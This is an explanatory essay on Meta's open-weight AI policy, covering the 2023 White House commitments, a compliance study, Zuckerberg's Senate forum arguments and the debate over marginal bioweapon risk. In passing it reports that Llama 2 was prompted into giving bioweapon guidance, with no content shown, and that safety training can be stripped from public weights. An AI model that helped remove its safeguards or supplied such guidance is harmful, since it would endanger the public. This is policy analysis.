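Three days after releasing Llama 2, Meta joined Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Microsoft and OpenAI at the White House to announce eight voluntary commitments. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, represented the company. In FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments*, Clegg called them "an important first step in ensuring responsible guardrails". Meta had not been among the four companies whose chief executives met President Biden and Vice President Harris in May to discuss AI.

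The companies promised to red-team their models, share information about risks, protect model weights and reward outsiders who report faults. They also promised to help people recognise AI-made sound and images, publish what their models can and cannot do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change. They intended the promises to last until regulation covered the same ground, and the text set no penalties for breaking them.

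The wording of the third commitment in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) explains why Meta could sign. The companies agreed to protect "proprietary and unreleased model weights" by limiting access to staff who needed it, watching for insider threats and storing the weights securely, to reduce the risk of "unsanctioned release". Meta had released Llama 2's weights on purpose, so neither phrase applied to them.

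The second phrase limited the commitments about particular models to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2 among the examples of that frontier. Llama 2 was well short of it. Touvron and colleagues acknowledged "a large gap in performance" between their best model and both GPT-4 and the largest PaLM 2. Meta had not released the weights of the 34-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, but that model was weaker still and so also out of scope.

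The commitments by definition excluded every model then on the market, including GPT-4, not just Meta's. But the wording suited a company that was behind, because it did not make clear whether "current" meant July 2023 or the date of each later release. If it meant the date of each release, a company that always stayed slightly behind the leader could keep releasing models without any being covered. The commitments would not have covered the original LLaMA either, so they did not address the kind of leak that had prompted the senators' letter.

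The White House's accompanying fact sheet went a little further. According to the copy in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the companies agreed that weights should be "released only when intended and when security risks are considered". The second condition could have mattered for Meta, but the fact sheet did not specify who should consider the risks or which risks should stop a release.

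Ee and O'Brien, two analysts at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, noticed the omission at the time. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* pointed out that the announcement gave no details on how a company should decide whether to release weights, or how the results of red-teaming should affect that decision. A company could find a dangerous ability in testing, report it and release the model anyway without clearly breaking its commitments. Ee and O'Brien were not surprised, because the seven companies disagreed about open release. If the White House had insisted on a rule, it would probably have had to weaken the rule or lose Meta's participation.

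### Did the companies keep their word?

The White House set up no system for checking whether companies kept their commitments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, published by Wang, Huang and colleagues in October 2025, was the first comprehensive attempt to check. It covered all 16 companies that had signed by then. The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave a company a point for an indicator only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what it promised. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

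OpenAI came first with 83.3 per cent and Apple last with 13.3. Meta scored 66.7 per cent, or 20 of the 30 points, level with Amazon and behind OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17 per cent. (The paper also gives 22.9 per cent in one place, but 17 matches its list of company scores.) Eleven companies, including Meta, scored zero on this commitment.

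Meta's zero is hard to interpret. The three indicators were whether a company secured its weights, ran a programme to detect insider threats and restricted access to staff who needed it. Wang and colleagues judged each company by its main model and made no separate allowance for open weights. Anybody could download Llama 3.3, Meta's main model at the end of 2024, so restricting access to it would have been pointless. The researchers were more generous on labelling AI-made sound and images, where companies whose models produced neither could get full marks. Meta could still have described how it guards models before release. The zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence of such safeguards, not that Meta's security was bad. They acknowledged that companies have good reasons not to publish every detail of their security.

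Meta earned points for public reporting by publishing material on its models' abilities and limits. It had claimed that these publications also met its promise to share information, but Wang and colleagues required evidence that a company shared information it had not made public. Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that shares such information, in May 2024, ten months after four of the other signatories founded it.

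The researchers also noted that the White House changed the scope of the commitments in September 2023, when eight more companies signed. The new version covered any model more powerful than the signing company's own best. That wording would have covered a successor to Llama 2 even if it was less powerful than GPT-4. Meta would then have had to red-team the model and report the results, but could still have released the weights.

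The commitments outlasted Biden's executive order on AI, which his successor rescinded, but companies have been retreating from other safety pledges. In July 2026, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reported on a review for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. The reviewers concluded that Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development if their systems approached set danger thresholds.

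## Did Zuckerberg's argument to the Senate hold up?

On 13 September 2023, less than two months after Meta joined the White House commitments, Zuckerberg made his case for open models to the Senate at the first AI Insight Forum. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, had convened the forum as part of a series of closed meetings that he hoped would lead to legislation. He ran it with another Democrat, Martin Heinrich, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds and Todd Young.

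Almost two dozen guests came, including Altman, Nadella, Elon Musk, Bill Gates and the heads of Google and Nvidia. The senators also heard from union leaders Liz Shuler and Randi Weingarten, according to Fox Business' *Tech ethics expert warns AI race will 'end in tragedy'*. Each guest had three minutes to speak, Jalonick and O'Brien (2023) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Bill Gates huddle for hours*. Schumer invited all 100 senators but kept out the press and the public. He defended the format by saying senators needed to hear from experts in a highly technical field, Confino (2023) reported in *As Musk and Zuckerberg visit the Senate to advise on AI policy*.

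Hawley refused to attend what he called a "giant cocktail party for big tech". He objected to inviting "the biggest monopolists in the world" to advise Congress in private. He had a particular reason to want a public hearing, since he had sent Zuckerberg nine questions in June and Meta's public answers were patchy. He and Blumenthal had also just proposed a rival plan that would require companies to get a licence for high-risk AI. Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, complained that senators were sitting there without asking questions.

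Meta published Zuckerberg's opening statement in *Mark Zuckerberg's Remarks at AI Forum* (Zuckerberg, 2023), marked "as prepared for delivery". At about 700 words, it is too long for three minutes at an ordinary speaking pace, so he may have cut some of it. But an attendee told the Associated Press that he raised the question of open and closed models.

Zuckerberg named two "defining issues", safety and access. On safety, he said companies were responsible for building and releasing products carefully, and he pointed to the red-teaming of Llama 2. On access, he said that having state-of-the-art AI would increasingly determine the opportunities of people, companies and whole economies. These goals conflict when a model's weights are open, because a model that is easy for a start-up to get is also easy for a fraudster to get, but he treated them as separate issues.

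Zuckerberg stressed that "we're not zealots about this". He said that Meta did not open source everything and that closed models were good too. He called openness the responsible approach "based on where the technology is now" and gave four arguments for it.

### An American standard

Zuckerberg thought American companies should define the technical standard that the world uses, because they could work with the US government to shape the models. He warned that "the next leading open source model is out of Abu Dhabi", presumably meaning Falcon. A week earlier, the Emirati institute behind Falcon had released a version with 180 billion parameters, which scored higher than Llama 2 on Hugging Face's public ranking.

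Meta did influence how others built models, including the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose first language models largely followed LLaMA's design. But this kind of influence gave Meta little control over how others used its models. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers at institutions linked to China's army had adapted an early Llama model with 13 billion parameters into a tool for military intelligence. Meta's terms prohibited military use, and the company said it had not authorised this. The model was small and old, so its military value was probably slight, but neither Meta nor the US government could shape what the researchers did after downloading it. Within a week of the report, Meta had opened Llama to American defence agencies and their contractors.

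Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook executive, made a broader accusation in April 2025. She told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the company had briefed China on American AI efforts in order to grow its business there, Fortune (2025) reported. Meta called her testimony false. Her account, if true, would count against Meta as a champion of American leadership, but it would not settle whether open release helps America.

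Zuckerberg was right that other countries would compete, although the main challenge came from China. In October 2026 Meta released Muse Spark Open, which the researcher Nathan Lambert ranked as the strongest American open model by a wide margin, but behind two Chinese models from that summer, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 (*Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, 2026). Without Muse Spark Open and Beam, another new American model, more than 20 Chinese open models would have been better than the best Western one. Lambert thought the gap between the US and China had roughly halved. He also found that Western open models attract far more users than Chinese models of similar size and performance, so the country with the best open model does not necessarily set the standard.

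Zuckerberg blames part of the American lag on restrictions on training data. He may be partly right, but Meta would benefit from looser rules, and it had also added to the lag by keeping its main new model closed that spring.

### Safeguards that most people will use

Zuckerberg's second argument was that Meta could build safeguards into its models by choosing the training data, red-teaming and fine-tuning. He also said "safety-minded cloud providers" would add filters to the systems that "most people will actually use".

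That last phrase is accurate, but it also shows the limits of the argument. Most people use a model unmodified, often through a company that hosts it, and safeguards can block much of the harmful output they would otherwise see. But later research found that people can remove a model's safety training once its weights are public, and a cloud company's filters don't apply to a copy on somebody's own computer. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data should be a more lasting safeguard because the model never learns it, but this may also remove knowledge that honest scientists need.

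Meta now treats open release as needing extra precautions. In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta wrote that it gave the model additional safety training because open weights "carry their own considerations", and it reported strong safeguards in every risk category it measured. Lambert estimated that this training lowered the model's score on a general index of ability by only about one point, which makes it well worth doing. But good results on the model as Meta released it do not show how an altered copy would behave.

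### Can outsiders inspect and repair a model?

Zuckerberg told the senators it was "generally accepted" that open-source software is safer, because more people can find its faults and share the solutions. He had given a fuller version of this argument on the Lex Fridman Podcast in June, contrasting open software with products whose makers rely on "security through obscurity", hoping attackers will not find hidden faults. He also thought openness would improve the chances of good "alignment", which means getting a model to behave as people intend.

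Opening software to outside scrutiny improves it if somebody examines the code. A serious flaw in OpenSSL, an open-source program that protected much of the web's traffic, went unnoticed for about two years before researchers found it in 2014. They could then identify the faulty lines and correct them.

Nobody can read a model's weights in that way, because no single number among the billions determines whether it will write a fraudulent letter. Outsiders who have the weights can still learn more than customers of a closed model, because they can measure what happens inside the model and try different ways of training it. Zuckerberg told Fridman that Meta was learning from outsiders' attempts to make LLaMA safer. Openness helps research, but researchers still find a model's faults mostly by testing its behaviour, and they cannot test every possible request.

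Models are also harder to repair than ordinary software. Retraining changes many weights at once, so it can suppress a fault when a request is worded one way and leave it when the wording changes. As the senators had pointed out in June, nobody has to install the repaired version. A bank wants to fix faulty software because the fault puts the bank at risk, but a fraudster wants to keep a fault he can exploit. The comparison with software therefore holds for accidental errors but not for deliberate misuse.

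Schumer accepted part of the argument. Closing the eighth forum in December, he said that competition among open-source developers could help improve safety and security controls, but only if the leading developers took "a more modular and open approach" (Schumer, 2023, *Senator Schumer Closing Statement*). He also wanted enforceable guardrails.

By August 2026 Zuckerberg was making a better version of the case. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, he wrote that open models help people to repair other software, citing Hugging Face, which had used them to fix vulnerabilities after a security incident. This version concerns ordinary programs, whose owners want them repaired. But the defenders have to work faster than the attackers, who can download the same models. Zuckerberg proposed giving the government early versions of new models so that it could secure critical systems before release.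 This precaution is sensible, and it implies that giving everyone a model at the same moment does not automatically favour the defenders.

### Access to a model and the power to make one

Zuckerberg also argued that open source "democratizes access" and so helps smaller businesses compete. Outsiders built Alpaca and llama.cpp within weeks of the first LLaMA release, which supports his argument.

But open release spreads the use of a model more than the ability to make one. Zuckerberg had told Fridman that training a state-of-the-art model took "hundreds of millions of dollars of infrastructure", which few organisations could afford. A business that builds on Llama can keep its copy for ever, but it depends on Meta for a better one. In April 2026 Meta introduced Muse Spark, which The Decoder described as the company's first AI model without open weights. Zuckerberg said then that new open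 models would follow, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). The first, Muse Glimmer, came in August. Developers who did not want to wait could use a Chinese model, so competition between several makers of open models probably protects them better than a promise from any one maker.

The best open models are also too large for most people's computers. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters. Meta advertises that it runs at home on two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. At two bytes per parameter, the weights would fill about 1.6 terabytes, so those two machines need a version with rounded weights. Most people will have to rent access from a hosting company, although they can choose between several. The licence also requires companies that earn more than $20 million a month and build products on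 the model to get separate permission from Meta, Lambert reported. This gives Meta some control over the largest competitors of the smaller firms that can use the model for free.

### Harris's challenge and marginal risk

The sharpest exchange at the forum concerned biological weapons. Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns against harmful technology, said his team had got Llama 2 to explain how to make a biological weapon. Accounts of Zuckerberg's reply differ. Two senators who were there told reporters that he said anyone could find such a guide on YouTube, and that Harris disputed this. According to Benzinga's *Zuckerberg's Takedown Of Meta AI Bioweapon Access Claims*, which cites Politico, he found the same information with a Google search while the room laughed. Benzinga's account is second-hand and partly machine-written, so the senators' version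 deserves more weight. Harris, Barcay and Raskin also discuss criticising Meta's model in front of Zuckerberg in *Inside the First AI Insight Forum in Washington*.

In both versions Zuckerberg was arguing about marginal risk, the harm a released model makes possible beyond what people could already do with other tools. Suppose one attempted fraud in 1,000 succeeds when the fraudster has only a search engine, and two in 1,000 succeed when the fraudster also has a model. The marginal risk is one in 1,000, even though the model played some part in both successes.

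Neither Harris nor Zuckerberg compared for the senators how much Llama 2 and a web search would help a novice. Harris's demonstration showed that Llama 2 would answer, but not that its answer was correct or would get a novice further than a search would. There was reason to doubt both. In July, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told Blumenthal and Hawley's subcommittee that the models of the day could supply only some of the missing steps, and not reliably. Llama 2 was weaker than the best of those models. But Zuckerberg's reply that the same facts were online did not show that a model and a search engine are equally useful. A search engine returns scattered pages of uneven quality, while a model can pull material together and answer follow-up questions.

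In January 2024 the research institute RAND published a study in which teams planned a biological attack, some with only the internet and others with a chatbot too. Experts judged the two sets of plans about equally workable. OpenAI tested 100 people with biology training and found that access to GPT-4 improved their answers slightly, but too little to rule out chance. Both studies were small. They favour Zuckerberg's side of the argument for the models of 2023 but don't settle it for later ones. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra protections because it could no longer rule out that the model would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons, and OpenAI took a similar precaution with a new product in July. Several of those protections depend on the company controlling access to the model, which nobody can do once the weights are public.

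Biden's executive order had asked the Commerce Department to study open weights. The department reported in July 2024 that the evidence did not justify restricting them, but that it could not rule out future restrictions. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew. Federal policy then became friendlier to openness. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models and exempted open ones, and the Trump administration withdrew the rule in May. In its AI Action Plan that July, the Trump administration encouraged open models, partly because they might become global standards, much as Zuckerberg had told the senators two years earlier.

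Marginal risk is a fair test of a single release, but each release adds to what people can already do, which makes the next one look less harmful. Stronger Chinese models were already free to download when Meta released Muse Spark Open, so by this measure Meta probably added little danger. If every developer reasons this way, the total risk can rise a lot even though no single release seems to matter much.

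### The reservation about superintelligence

Zuckerberg attached one condition to his argument. In June 2023 he told Fridman that if Meta had something closer to superintelligence, "you'd have to discuss that more". Meta had not decided what it would do then, and he thought there was a good chance that point was far off. In September he was a little firmer, telling the senators that if systems got close to superintelligence, "these equities will shift and we'll reconsider this approach". He promised only to reconsider and named no test or level of ability that would show the time had come, so nobody could have held him to it.

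In his July 2024 essay on open source, Zuckerberg called openness "necessary for a positive AI future", though he conceded on a podcast that year that a big change in AI's capabilities might make release unsafe. In July 2025 he sounded more cautious, writing that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, took this as a sign that Meta might be preparing to scale back its open releases, and Muse Spark confirmed this in April 2026.

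In the August 2026 essay, he drew nearly the opposite lesson. He expected people to have superintelligence within a few years and thought the danger was that too few of them would control it. The "most dangerous scenario", he wrote, would be leading laboratories training powerful models "and keeping them for themselves". According to Fortune (2026), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute replied that Meta's path was "ultimately one of human replacement and disempowerment" and called for a pause in advanced AI development. In *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, Nolan (2026) saw the renewed emphasis on openness partly as an attempt to regain momentum after Meta's recent models had fallen short of its rivals'.

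The essay did add one check that Zuckerberg had not offered the Senate. He wrote that Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release met them. However, he controls most of the shareholder votes, so he has the final say over who the directors are. Meta has since said that Muse Spark Open met the release thresholds in its internal framework, which covers the most severe risks. Zuckerberg has still not said what would count as close to superintelligence.

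Meta's releases that October were more cautious than the essay. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) introduced the company's most capable models on 12 October, and Meta offered them through its programming interface without publishing the weights. Three days later it released the weaker Muse Spark Open for download. According to Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026), Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, said the company generally does not open source its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance. This is not quite the scenario Zuckerberg had warned about, because outside developers can use Muse Wonder, though only on Meta's terms. It also does not show that Meta has applied his reservation about superintelligence, because a company that offers its best model through a programming interface also has an ordinary commercial reason to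 keep the weights private. In 2023 Zuckerberg could say that Meta had no such business to protect.
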